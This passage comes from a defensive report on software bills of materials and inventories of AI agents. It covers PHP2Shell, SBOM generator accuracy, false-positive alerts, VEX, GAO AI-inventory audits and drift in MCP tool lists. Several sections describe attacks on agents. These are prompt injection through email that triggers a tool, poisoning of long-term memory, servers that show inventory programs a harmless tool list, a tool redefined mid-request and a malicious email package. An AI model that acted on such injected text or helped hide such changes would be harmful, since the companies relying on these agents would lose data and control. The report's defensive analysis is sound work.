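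A good component list would become more valuable to the slow organisation if the rest of its process sped up. If it used AI tools to test and install updates, and this cut the last two stages from 54 days to six, its total would fall to 12 days and locating would account for 42% of that time.

Some evidence suggests that slow organisations are the more common kind. Sonatype reports that companies leave 80% of their applications' components without an upgrade for more than a year, and that about 95% of the vulnerable versions have a safer alternative. Nearly three years after the Log4j flaw became public, and long after a fix was available, 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions. Some of the teams responsible may not have known that their software was fetching Log4j through another component, which an SBOM could have shown them. The download counts don't distinguish these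 teams from those that knew and didn't upgrade.

The table also leaves out copies that nobody finds. Suppose an organisation runs the faulty library on 100 servers, repairs 95 of them after 20 days, and forgets the other five for two years. The average exposure is about 55 days per server, and the five forgotten servers account for two-thirds of it. If staff used a list to find those five in time for the same 20-day repair, the average would fall by 64%. Finding forgotten copies could easily be the most important use of a list, and a study that measured only repair times would miss it.

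A component list can also add work, because staff have to investigate each alert, including false positives (alerts about flaws that do not affect the product). If they spend two days on false positives, the net saving falls from five days to three.

When an agent gains a new capability, by contrast, most of the delay is in learning of the change. Nobody publishes a warning when an engineer adds a web tool to the invoice agent, but once the company hears about the tool, it knows where to find it. If the company reviews its agents once a year, a tool added at a random time will go unnoticed for six months on average. A weekly comparison of inventories would reduce that to three or four days, provided that the inventory is accurate and someone reads the result.

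### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, defenders faced another flaw on the scale of Log4j. PHP2Shell, a pair of vulnerabilities in the programming language PHP, let attackers run code on a server without logging in. Some 70% of websites use PHP. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026, the security company Calif used AI to help turn them into working attacks.

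Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October. The PHP project did not release fixes until 21 October, so a component list could not have helped anyone install one during those four days. A list could have helped from 20 October, when the details leaked, because operators who knew where they ran PHP could at least have taken those sites offline.

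PHP is easy to find on ordinary websites because many servers include their exact PHP version in every response. ZAP (2026), a free scanner for web applications, added a check that compares these versions with a list of known flaws. *Critical RCE vulnerability in PHP* (Kienow, 2026), a guide for customers of the network-scanning company runZero, came out on the day of the leak. Velociraptor's *Generic.Applications.PHPInventory* gathers PHP versions from an organisation's own computers, with a warning that an unknown version does not mean the computer is safe. As with Log4j, much of the help available was in searching running systems, including by building an inventory on the spot.

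A component list prepared in advance can miss vulnerable software. Many companies run software from container images, files that package a program with everything it needs. Libman (2026), in *Finding PHP2Shell in Kubernetes, Including the PHP Trivy Can't See*, used the scanner Trivy to check an official image of WordPress, the website software. Trivy reported 1,259 vulnerabilities but none in PHP, the language WordPress is written in, even though the image contained an affected version. The image's makers had compiled PHP from source code, so it was missing from the database of installed packages that Trivy reads. Another tool, Syft, lists PHP because it reads the version from the PHP program file itself.

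Libman works for the company behind Radar, a rival way of finding the PHP that Trivy missed, but the explanation is specific and easy to check. A company that searched Trivy's results for PHP would have found nothing and might have concluded that it was safe, whereas a company with no list would probably have checked its servers. In the arithmetic above, a server wrongly labelled "not affected" moves into the forgotten group.

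The nearest thing to a comparison between organisations with and without a list comes from a developer's blog. In *php2shell*, Deniz (2026) says he had automated upgrades for his own sites and an inventory of which server ran which version of PHP, and could start as soon as the fixes came out. A client had more than 300 sites, some of them untouched for years, and no inventory anyone trusted. Five people, each with a subscription to the AI model Claude, divided up the client's sites in a shared document and had them ready for the upgrade within 24 hours.

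Deniz concludes that nobody wants to be building an inventory on the day a flaw comes out. This seems right, but a lot of work remained after the search. About 100 of the client's sites were already fine, another 100 or so needed a newer operating system or a different server, and roughly 100 needed code changes before they could run a supported version of PHP. A perfect inventory would have identified these sites immediately but left all of that work to do. The ZAP developers note that PHP 8.1 and older versions are affected but will not get official fixes, so many owners of old sites faced a similar upgrade.

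The comparison is limited because Deniz's own sites had automation as well as an inventory, he does not say how many there were, and he had presumably looked after them better. He also works on Unolia, the product that supplied the inventory. His list of servers and versions is closer to the general inventory the Board recommended for everyone than to an SBOM from a supplier.

A supplier's SBOM would be more useful for products that the buyer cannot easily open, but most of these were not urgent to fix. Sanabria, a security researcher, noted during the second week that PHP also runs inside old home routers, network storage devices and many business appliances. The owner of a storage device has little reason to suspect that it contains PHP, and an SBOM could show whether it does in seconds. But Sanabria considered these devices low risk unless they were open to untrusted networks, and advised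 people to repair public websites first.

Whittaker reports that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacking, but inventories deserve little credit for this. By the second week, Sanabria had seen attacks on decoy servers but no evidence of real breaches, and attributed this partly to luck, because the flaws were very hard to exploit and the public attack programs did not seem to work. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

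### Malicious packages

Log4j and PHP2Shell began with honest mistakes in useful software. Component lists have a different role against malicious packages, which somebody has written or altered to do harm. Sonatype logged 512,847 malicious packages in about a year from November 2023, an increase of 156%. The company argues that an SBOM requirement first proposed in 2014 could have prevented today's supply-chain attacks if the US had adopted it.

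That is hard to believe, since an SBOM would not have exposed the attack on XZ Utils. Sonatype also reports that a vigilant developer found the malicious code by chance, days before the major versions of Linux were due to adopt it.

Component lists are more useful for cleaning up after an attack, but they cannot undo the damage. Suppose a malicious release is available for three hours and steals passwords as soon as a developer installs it. By the time anyone publishes a warning, the passwords have been stolen. A record of what the developer installed would still help the company decide which passwords to change and which machines to clean.

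An SBOM usually describes a finished product, but Sonatype reports that many of the newer attacks target developers and the automated systems that build software. If a developer installs the malicious release and replaces it before the product ships, the product's SBOM will correctly omit it. The company would also need a record of every component installed by its developers and build systems, including those that never reached a customer.

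### A study that could settle the question

None of this evidence isolates the effect of having a component list. To do that, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar organisations with and without one.

A government could test whether SBOMs speed up fixes by introducing them to a large number of agencies or public hospitals in random order. It could hardly give them all the tools and training at once anyway. Those still waiting would serve as the comparison group for a year or two. Both groups would keep their existing scanners, to test Lorenc's objection that SBOMs add nothing to what scanners already do. The study should follow hundreds of ordinary vulnerabilities, since a crisis like Log4j is rare and gets unusual attention.

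For each flaw, the agencies would record when they learned of it, located the copies, decided what to do and finished the repair. If locating became faster but the total time stayed the same, the lists would be helping agencies find copies, but deciding or repairing would still be causing delays. If no step became faster, either the lists were poor or nobody used them. The results would support CISA's claim only if the total time fell. The researchers would also need to search some systems thoroughly afterwards to count the copies each group had missed.

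It would be better not to rely on the agencies' own reports of when they finished. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* already measures something similar from the outside. The company scans the internet and records the day it first sees a previously vulnerable service running a repaired version. The method misses systems that are not on the public internet or do not reveal their version. It can also count a repaired server as vulnerable. Libman gives the example of AlmaLinux, a version of Linux whose makers added the PHP fixes to an older release without changing PHP's version number. Errors like these would matter less in a randomised study, because they should affect both groups about equally.

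A cheaper study could compare products within a single company that came with an SBOM to those that did not, for the same flaw and with the same staff. This would remove differences between companies, but suppliers that provide SBOMs may also issue fixes sooner, so the study could fairly compare only the time staff spent locating the flaw.

New laws that require component lists are awkward natural experiments. The Cyber Resilience Act's SBOM duty starts on the same day as most of its other security duties, so if manufacturers fix flaws faster in 2028, it will be hard to tell which duty caused the change. US medical devices from before and after March 2023 can also be compared, but the newer ones may get fixes sooner simply because they are easier to update.

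## How accurate are the lists, and how many of their alerts matter?

Generators can list a program's packages almost perfectly if they start from a lock file, at least in some programming languages. But most of the alerts raised from an accurate list can still be useless. Zhou and colleagues checked 113 such alerts by hand and found that only nine mattered. With AI, the problems start with the list itself, because many US government agencies have struggled even to record which AI they use.

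### Why two generators disagree

A generator that has only a project file lacks the exact versions and indirect components that a lock file would list. Some generators guess them, and others leave them out.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of gym, a popular Python library for training AI by trial and error. Its project file names 15 components, but two widely used generators, Syft and Trivy, listed only the five with an exact version. When the researchers used a package manager to work out everything gym needs and record it in a lock file, both generators listed the same 32 components, more than six times as many as before.

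To see whether this holds more generally, the researchers collected 2,414 open-source repositories (online stores of a project's code) in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP. Only 741 had a lock file, and scripts produced one for another 1,195. This was easy in Rust, but in Python the scripts succeeded for only 42 of 220 projects, mainly because Python projects use many different build tools. Syft and Trivy produced identical lists from the lock files, and these lists matched all of the about 272,000 entries.

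This shows that the generators copy lock files accurately. The test scored their output against those same lock files, so it couldn't check whether a lock file matches the program a customer runs.

The result also does not extend to JavaScript, which has the largest collection of packages of any language. Zhou and colleagues left it out because Syft and Trivy returned empty lists for its usual lock file. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of both generators and a third, cdxgen, on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. The table shows what share of the packages in the lock files each generator listed, on average.

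| Generator | JavaScript, with lock files | Rust, with lock files | Rust, project file only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syft | 44% | 100% | Empty list |
| Trivy | 33% | 84% | Empty list |
| cdxgen | 99% | 99% | 3% |

Most of the JavaScript gap is deliberate. Syft and Trivy usually leave out development dependencies, the components that developers use to build and test a program but do not ship with it. For one JavaScript project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished program needs and none of the 4,930 development packages. That is defensible if the list is for customers, but it is a bad choice for a company worried about malicious packages that attack its developers' machines.

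Syft also applies the rule inconsistently. It leaves out development packages for projects that use the package manager npm but includes them for two rival package managers, and a reader of the finished list would have no easy way to tell whether they were left out. Trivy's 84% on Rust conflicts with the perfect match that Zhou and colleagues found. The two studies used different versions of Trivy, and Prado and colleagues warn that findings about particular tools may not last.

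The empty lists are more dangerous than the short ones. Syft and Trivy gave no error or warning when they found no lock file, so someone could easily take an empty list to mean that the program has no outside components.

A generator may find a component but list it under the wrong name. In one project, the package called "react-dom" was really a substitute made by someone else. Syft listed the substitute's real name, while the other two generators listed "react-dom". A scanner using those two generators' lists would check for flaws in the original react-dom, which the project doesn't contain, and miss flaws in the substitute.

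### What counts as a component

Lock files cover only what a package manager installs. In *Poking Around in the Dark*, Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) planted known components in 45 small test programs in six languages, then ran five generators on each with their default settings. The generators found most components that came through a package manager. None found a source file that the researchers copied into a program, and none detected a program's use of the standard C library already installed on the computer. They mostly missed code that a program loads while running, though all five found a Go plugin, because every Go project must declare its components.

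Some of these omissions are failures of the tools, but official bodies also disagree about what the tools should find. Reichmann and colleagues read the German cybersecurity agency's definition of a component as including code that a program loads while running, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as excluding it. They propose counting any third-party part that ships as executable code or runs with the product, since any such part could introduce a vulnerability. This rule is sensible for ordinary software, but it deliberately excludes outside services, which include many of an agent's tools.

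### The generator affects the alerts

In a master's thesis at Montana State University, *Using Software Bill of Materials for Software Supply Chain Security*, O'Donoghue (2024) examined how these differences affect the alerts. O'Donoghue made four lists for each of 2,313 container images, using two generators (Syft and Trivy) and both main formats, then searched the lists for known vulnerabilities with three scanners. The number of vulnerabilities found in the same image changed with the generator and with the format, although a format is only a way of writing the information down.

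Scanners can also disagree about the same list. In another part of the thesis, O'Donoghue ran two scanners, Grype and Trivy (which is also a generator), on 1,151 existing SBOMs and found large disparities. Zhou and colleagues found almost no disparity on their lists from lock files, where Grype reported 5,615 vulnerabilities and Trivy 5,555. This is most likely because their lists were cleaner. A container image holds an operating system and finished programs, often without lock files, so the generator has to infer more.

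A fall in the number of alerts is weak evidence that a company's security has improved, because the company may only have changed the tool that generates its component inventories.

### Nine real alerts out of 113

Zhou and colleagues could not check thousands of alerts by hand, so they picked four repositories in each language, aiming for three with a typical number of alerts and one chosen at random. The paper's descriptions of the sampling conflict in places, but its results cover 16 repositories.

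| Language | Alerts | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 28 | 4 |
| Rust | 27 | 2 |
| Ruby | 40 | 3 |
| PHP | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 113 | 9 |

If a vulnerability notice named the faulty functions, the researchers searched the program for them. Otherwise they read the code. They judged 104 alerts (92.0%) to be false positives, mostly because the program never ran the faulty code. For example, the scanners raised ten alerts about activesupport, a large Ruby library. Almost all concerned attacks through web requests, but the program used only a small part of the library, which was unrelated to those attacks.

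Nine of the 113 alerts were real. If the alerts were a random sample, the true share of real ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. The uncertainty is greater than that because alerts from the same project are often alike, and all nine real ones came from four projects. None of the 16 projects had more than 15 alerts, so the result may not hold for a large commercial product. Still, most alerts from this kind of scanner probably don't matter, because the false ones had the same cause in all four languages.

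The study also doesn't show how many real flaws the scanners missed, because the researchers checked only the alerts. An alert that is false today can become true when a developer starts using another part of the library.

A false positive does little harm if the company can install the newer version without investigating. The 92% false-positive rate matters most where updates are slow or risky, because staff there need to know which updates they can put off. If each alert takes half an hour to investigate, staff would spend 50 hours on 100 alerts to find eight real flaws, or more than six hours per flaw. Zhou and colleagues worry that developers who receive so many irrelevant alerts will start to ignore the real ones too.

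### Removing alerts about unused code

Reachability analysis traces which functions a program can call, directly or through other functions. If the program can't call the faulty function, developers can dismiss the alert. Zhou and colleagues applied a version of this analysis to their 113 alerts and report that it removed 61.9% of the false alarms.

Based on that figure, 100 alerts would shrink to about 43, of which eight would be real and 35 false. The paper's own counts give a slightly better result, with 42 of the 113 alerts remaining (about 37 in every 100), including all nine real ones. In both cases, about four in five of the remaining alerts are false. At half an hour per alert, staff would spend roughly two and a half hours for each real flaw.

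Both calculations assume that the analysis never discards a real alert. It discarded none of the nine, but this is weak evidence, because a method that discarded a tenth of real alerts would still have a 39% chance of keeping all nine. The study also did not cover programs that load code while running, which are particularly hard to trace.

The researchers also automated the analysis for 12 well-known Go projects, using releases from early 2025. This reduced the number of alerts from 121 to 31. Some of the 31 may also be irrelevant, because the tool checked only whether the faulty function was present in the finished program. The tool also found one new vulnerability that the program could reach in the latest versions of the same projects, and the maintainers fixed it.

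Go was the easy case because its vulnerability database records the names of faulty functions in a form that software can read. Most other databases mention them only in prose, if at all. Developers of the major tools told Zhou and colleagues that extracting the names at scale was an unsolved problem. AI models that can read the notices and the code may make extraction much less work, but someone would have to check that the models don't discard real alerts.

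### VEX and who does the checking

A supplier can do some of this checking for its customers. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a machine-readable format in which a supplier states whether a vulnerability affects its product. The four possible statuses are "affected", "not affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". If the accounting program never runs the faulty part of the PDF library, the program's supplier can publish "not affected", and customers can set their scanners to drop the alert.

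As Zhou and colleagues point out, VEX is only a means of communication. Someone at the supplier still has to work out whether the faulty code runs. Having the supplier do this can save a lot of time overall. If 1,000 customers would each spend half an hour on an alert, that is 500 hours, while a supplier with the source code might need two. But the supplier does the work and the customers get most of the benefit. A supplier in a hurry also has a reason to answer "not affected" without checking carefully.

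Fucci, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description*, tested whether open-source maintainers wanted VEX. They chose 40 active projects that already published SBOMs, wrote a VEX file for each from a scanner's results, and proposed adding it to the project. After 60 days, the maintainers had accepted two of the files, rejected 10, and had not reviewed the other 28.

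The lack of replies is weak evidence about VEX, since busy maintainers often ignore suggestions from strangers. Maintainers who rejected the files feared that the files would go out of date and misrepresent their projects' security, and they wanted software to update them automatically with each new SBOM. Some already used scanners and saw no need for another file. Only five maintainers answered the researchers' survey, and three of them thought adding vulnerability information was useful.

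Fucci and colleagues recommend building VEX into the automated process that produces the SBOM. That would keep the files current, but software would also have to make the judgements. *Vexed by VEX Tools* (2025) compared seven tools that generate VEX information for container images and found little agreement among them. The choice of vulnerability database affected the results most.

### Lists that projects publish

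Most of these experiments use lists that researchers generated themselves. In *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub*, Novikov, Fucci and colleagues (2025) instead looked for lists that projects had published for a practical purpose, such as security or licensing. They searched 26,823 repositories and found 620 SBOMs in only 152 repositories, about 0.6% of the total.

The average quality score was 7.07 out of 10, which Novikov and colleagues consider good. But the score mainly reflects whether an SBOM has the recommended fields in the right form, so a list that omitted half of a program's components could still score well. Even by this standard, the SBOMs had large gaps, as 22% contained no licence information.

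The researchers also ran a vulnerability scanner on the 620 lists, and for 22% of them it failed to get any information from the vulnerability databases. They blame immature tools more than the lists. Whatever the cause, a company that depended on one of those SBOMs couldn't judge or fix flaws that the scanner never reported.

### Audits of AI inventories

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly examined those agencies' AI inventories. These list uses of AI, such as analysing photographs from drones, and not the components of each system. They are still useful evidence, because an organisation can't list an agent's components if it doesn't know it has the agent.

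GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed inventories from 20 agencies, which together reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five gave complete information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors. Some did not record whether a system was running or only planned. Two agencies listed uses that they later decided were not AI. The Department of Homeland Security sent GAO a newer inventory in response, but GAO found that it still had gaps.

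More recent audits are not much more encouraging. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the inventory of the US tax agency, the IRS, grew from 10 AI uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025 but still did not include all the ways the agency was using AI. Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts* reports that over a quarter of the entries lacked information on how the AI was supposed to benefit the agency. That omission matters much less for security than leaving a system out of the inventory.

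The Small Business Administration did worse. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the agency published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, although the law required one every year. Its first inventory appeared in March 2026 and listed seven uses. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* recommends that the agency adopt policies to make sure it complies.

Component lists could be better than these inventories of uses, which depend on staff reporting what they do, because software can generate much of a component list. But somebody has to run the generator on each system first. If an office starts using an agent without telling anyone, even an accurate generator will not list its parts.

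### From libraries to agents

Many of the alerts about the invoice agent's ordinary libraries will probably be irrelevant too, but the 8% figure comes from small open-source projects, so the figure for an agent may differ.

Alerts about new capabilities could easily have the same problem. Suppose a company has perfect inventories of 200 agents and software that flags every change in what they can do. The software flags 50 changes a week, two of which are dangerous. The other 48 are routine, such as adding a calendar tool to an agent that schedules meetings. Every flag is accurate, but 96% of them need no action, and a reviewer who approves 48 harmless changes a week may well approve the two dangerous ones out of habit.

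Reachability analysis is less help for agents. It works on ordinary software because the code determines which functions a program can call, but an agent's model chooses its tools as it runs, partly based on text it has just read. The invoice agent might not use its web tool for six months, then use it because of a single malicious email, so the company can't dismiss an alert about a tool just because the agent has never used it. It could dismiss the alert if something outside the model limited the tool, such as a host program that let it reach only an official register of companies.

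VEX doesn't transfer well to agents either. The supplier of an accounting program that contains the PDF library can examine the program once and tell every customer whether a flaw in the library affects it. The maker of the web tool can't do the same, because it doesn't know what else each customer's agent is connected to. The company has to check that itself, and check again whenever it connects something new.

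## Can an inventory keep up with an agent that changes while it runs?

An inventory can keep up with most changes to an agent's tools if software records each connection as it happens. A daily scan will miss nearly every tool that an agent uses only briefly, and a list made from source code leaves out any tools the agent adds later. Some changes never appear in the company's records because only the model's provider or the operator of a tool server knows about them.

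The invoice agent could change in at least six ways without anyone editing its program.

| Change | Record that would show it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attaches a tool during a session | A log of connections and of the tool lists received | The company, if it keeps one |
| A server changes its tool list or descriptions | Dated copies of the list | The company, if it saves them |
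| A tool behaves differently under the same description | The server's release history | The server's operator |
| A new model runs under the old name | The history of which model ran when | The model's provider |
| The agent gains a data source or a memory entry | Access settings, and a log of what the agent stores | The company, or the firm that hosts the memory |
| The agent writes itself a new skill | The history of files in the agent's workspace | The company, if it monitors those files |

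### How a tool list changes

Suppose another firm runs the server that connects the invoice agent to the payments database. The server offers one tool for looking up invoices and one for preparing payments, and the firm then adds a third that exports every supplier's bank details. The agent's program and settings stay the same. The host detects the third tool only when it next fetches the server's list of tools.

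The protocol's change notices help the host somewhat, though since July 2026 clients have had to subscribe to them. Model Context Protocol's TypeScript developer kit sends the notices automatically whenever a developer adds, updates or disables a tool, so a server built with it will usually report its changes unless its developer is trying to hide them. But a server on the same computer as the client loses its list of subscribers when the connection breaks, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), so a client that reconnects must subscribe again to get more notices.

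The summary of the July revision lists two other changes that matter for inventories (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every tool list now comes with a lifetime, which is how long clients can treat the list as fresh. A host that relies on a one-hour lifetime may work from an old list for 59 minutes if the server changes its tools a minute after the host fetches them. Tool lists also no longer vary between connections, so a separate inventory program should receive the same list as the agent.

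A server can still offer different tools depending on the features a client declares. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, compared two such declarations on 108 servers, and each server returned the same tool names for both. The protocol asks clients to identify themselves with each request, so a dishonest server could recognise an inventory program and send it a harmless list. It is therefore safest to save the list that the agent's own host received.

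Many servers have yet to adopt the July rules. Wang, Zhu and colleagues contacted the addresses of 1,000 randomly chosen entries in the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers. In November 2026, they could identify the protocol version that 549 of them used, and 73% of those responded only to the older one. Of 422 servers that had shown only the older version in October and were still readable a month later, just 27 had added the new one, and 16 of those shared a single domain.

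A notice is also useful only if the client acts on it. *MCP-38*, a March 2026 catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reports that clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. In *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the coding program Cursor, a user complains that the client drops the notices, so new tools do not appear until the session restarts. That fault delays new tools but gives nobody a chance to review them before they appear.

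### How often servers change

Three studies from 2026 measured how much MCP servers change, but only *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looked at the tools themselves. It traced the published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The servers' histories differ in length, so these figures do not give a monthly rate.

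Liu and colleagues also checked a separate group of remotely hosted servers every week. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. An inventory that still lists a server that no longer works overstates what the agent can do, which is usually less dangerous than leaving out a working server.

The other two studies used the official registry. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected 72,606 version records from it. None contains a tool definition, so the registry cannot be used to track changes to tools. The records do include each server's description, software packages and internet address. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51% had changed at least one of these.

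Kraishan calls a change "silent" if the server's identifiers stay the same while its description or destination changes, and found at least one silent change in 40.6% of these servers. For most of the affected servers, only the description had changed, which is less worrying than the 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

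In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. If the invoice agent used ten typical servers that changed independently, the chance of at least one entry changing in a month would be about 72% (1 − 0.881¹⁰). Most of those changes would be minor, since only 3.3% of servers changed their descriptions within 30 days.

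Three-quarters of the servers that Bharti observed for long enough never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Even so, Bharti found that rechecking only the top 5%, ranked by past changes, would catch only about a tenth of the servers whose descriptions changed next. Few servers had any record of earlier description changes, and about half of the new changes were in servers that had only just joined the registry.

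Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description, rechecking a server whenever the hash changes, and occasionally sweeping the whole registry. A company could do the same with the tool lists its agents receive. Comparing two hashes takes almost no computing, and a person would need to look only at the lists that had changed.

### The same description with different behaviour

Hashes of tool lists do not help if an operator changes the code behind a tool but not its description. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found examples in published software. Two releases of a server for Git, a program that tracks versions of files, described a tool identically, but the older release let a certain request create a file and the newer one rejected the same request. An older release of DBHub, a database server, changed data even in read-only mode, and a later release blocked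 such changes.

In both cases the newer release was safer, so an ordinary update would have removed a capability. But operators sometimes go back to an older release when a new one causes trouble, and this would restore the capability. Someone comparing tool lists from before and after the rollback would see no difference.

Recording the version of the program that runs on the server would reveal the change. A company that runs the server itself can put this version in its inventory, but with a remote server it relies on the operator to report it. Under the July revision, servers should identify themselves in every reply, and they can include a version number. Saving these numbers would reveal an honest operator's updates. However, Wang, Zhu and colleagues note that an operator can replace what runs at an address without changing the address.

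A tool can even change between the agent's request and the moment the server carries it out. Kim and Kang built a test tool with an optional recipient field. An AI model left the field blank, which was safe at the time. While the request waited for permission, the researchers changed what a blank field meant and sent a notice that the tool list had changed. In all 12 trials of this kind, the request went ahead with the new meaning. An inventory taken a minute before the request would have been correct, but it would not have shown the change.

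### A malicious update

In September 2025, a developer used an update to turn a working email tool into a spying tool. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send mail through the email service Postmark. Postmark says it had no part in the package and the developer was impersonating it. According to Koi Security, the company that exposed the attack, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to the developer.

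The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and that it had 1,643 downloads. This figure covers the whole package and may include repeat downloads, so it is not a count of victims.

A saved tool list would probably not have shown the change, because the new line was in the code and the tool still sent email. As with XZ Utils, an SBOM would have shown only a version change, from 1.0.15 to 1.0.16, as it would for any small fix.

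An SBOM would have become useful on 26 September, when OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a machine-readable record in a public vulnerability database, listed 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. A scanner that used this database could then have matched that version against a company's SBOMs. A scanner that relied on CVE numbers alone would have missed it, because no CVE number was available, according to Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025).

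By then the emails had already gone. Snyk advises users to search their mail logs for copies sent to the attacker's domain, but a company could also have used those logs to catch the theft as it began. The tool added a second recipient that the agent hadn't requested, so a program that compared the agent's requests with the mail service's log could have raised an alarm at the first email, even without a component inventory.

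### A new model under the old name

Customers cannot hash a hosted model's files, but they can test whether its answers have changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the same prompts to a hosted model and a reference copy, then used a statistical test to judge whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. They tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, and 11 answered differently from Meta's own weights. A host may slightly change a model's answers without committing fraud, for example by compressing the model to save money.

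A company has no reference copy of a closed model, but it can save the agent's answers to a set of prompts on the day it approves the agent and repeat the same prompts later. Smaller changes take more prompts to detect. Suppose the old model flags a certain kind of suspicious invoice 90% of the time and the new one 80%. The company would need about 200 answers from each date to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

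Detecting the change gets much harder if the provider sends only some requests to the new model. If a tenth of requests go there, the overall rate falls only from 90% to 89%, and the company would need nearly 15,000 answers from each date. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also found that tests based only on a model's text are weak at detecting subtle or partial substitution. It suggests using secure hardware to prove which model is answering.

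This approach is called attestation, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The provider loads the model inside a protected part of a processor.
2. The processor computes a hash of the model's files and signs it with a key that the chip's maker built in.
3. The customer checks the signature and enters the hash in its AI-BOM.
4. The customer repeats the check later. A different hash means a different model.

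The weights stay secret because nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash. The entry that must now be listed as "unknown" under the G7 guidance would instead hold a value that changes when the model changes.

Attestation requires the provider's cooperation, and customers have to trust the chip's maker. They also need proof that their own requests go to the protected processor. Even then, a new hash would show only that the files had changed, not whether the new model is more likely to obey instructions in a stranger's email, so the company would still have to repeat its tests. A provider could also change the model's behaviour through hidden instructions or filters, which the hash would not cover unless the provider included them.

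A contract that requires the provider to announce model changes is much simpler than attestation. It relies on the provider's word, but most providers have little reason to lie about an ordinary upgrade. If a company is mainly worried about unannounced upgrades, the contract and a small set of prompts, run repeatedly, would probably achieve most of what attestation could.

### Data, memory and skills

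The company's access settings record when an administrator connects the invoice agent to a second mailbox, but not when a colleague adds documents to a folder the agent can already read. The inventory still lists the same folder, even though the agent now has new material to act on, some of which may come from strangers.

Memory raises the same problem over a longer period. Chu describes how a malicious document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing looking unusual at either point. Planting such an entry may not be difficult. In one experiment Chu cites, attackers who could only send the agent ordinary queries succeeded 98.2% of the time.

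An agent BOM could record that the agent has a memory and where it is stored. Listing every entry would be less practical, because an agent that stores 50 entries a day would add about 1,500 a month. Logging the source of each entry when the agent writes it would be more useful. If the company later discovers that a sender is malicious, it can delete every entry that came from that sender's emails.

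A skill that an agent writes for itself is closer to an ordinary software component. Suppose the invoice agent keeps failing to match one supplier's invoices, so it writes a short script that searches the payments database differently and saves it for future sessions. An SBOM made on the day of release would not list the script, which did not exist yet. Monitoring software in the agent's workspace could record the new file and its hash within seconds. The agent should not be able to edit that record, since it can presumably edit everything else in the workspace.

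### What source code leaves out

Most inventory generators read a program's files, as SBOM generators do. In *AGENTFLOW*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared their own generator, AgentFlow, with three others on 100 Python agent programs.

| Generator | Total entries | Agents | Tools and similar capabilities | Links between an agent and a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drako | 971 | 141 | 194 | None |
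| Trusera | 3,615 | None | None | None |
| Cisco | 141 | 17 | 4 | None |
| AgentFlow | 2,295 | 784 | 565 | 403 |

Trusera produced the longest lists, but they consisted mainly of models, software packages and similar items, and identified no agents or tools. Drako found both but did not record which agent had which tool. For example, if a program had one agent that reads mail from strangers and another that releases payments, Drako's list would look the same after a developer moved the payments tool from the second agent to the first.

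Wang, Hou and colleagues designed AgentFlow to find such links, so its win on this measure is unsurprising. Still, the comparison suggests that the number of entries is a very poor guide to the quality of an agent BOM, since the longest one contained no agents.

AgentFlow, like any method based on source code, cannot identify tools that are named only outside the code. A program may contain an instruction to read server addresses from a settings file, connect to each server and offer the model every tool it finds. This instruction is the same whether the servers provide two tools or 20. The generator can record that the agent loads tools from outside, but not which ones.

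The researchers examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but for which AgentFlow had raised no alert, looking for ways untrusted text could reach those tools. They found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed, some of them in programs that attached tools while running. The study left out finished products such as Claude Code, where the user often decides what to connect after installation.

Settings files fill part of the gap because they contain the addresses. But *MCP-Eco* (2026), a public dataset that links MCP servers to the projects that use them, cautions researchers to distinguish configured connections from actual use. Settings files may list servers that the agent never calls and omit others that it does.

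### Scanning and logging

A company can avoid the limits of a source-code inventory by examining the agent while it runs. The simplest way is to scan it at regular intervals, but this misses any change that is reversed before the next scan. If a tool is present for 30 minutes at a random time of day and the company scans every 24 hours, the chance of catching it is 0.5 ÷ 24, or about 2%. A lasting change will show up in the next scan, after 12 hours on average.

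| Time between scans | Chance of seeing a tool present for 30 minutes | Average delay in seeing a lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2% | 12 hours |
| 6 hours | 8% | 3 hours |
| 1 hour | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 100% | 15 minutes |

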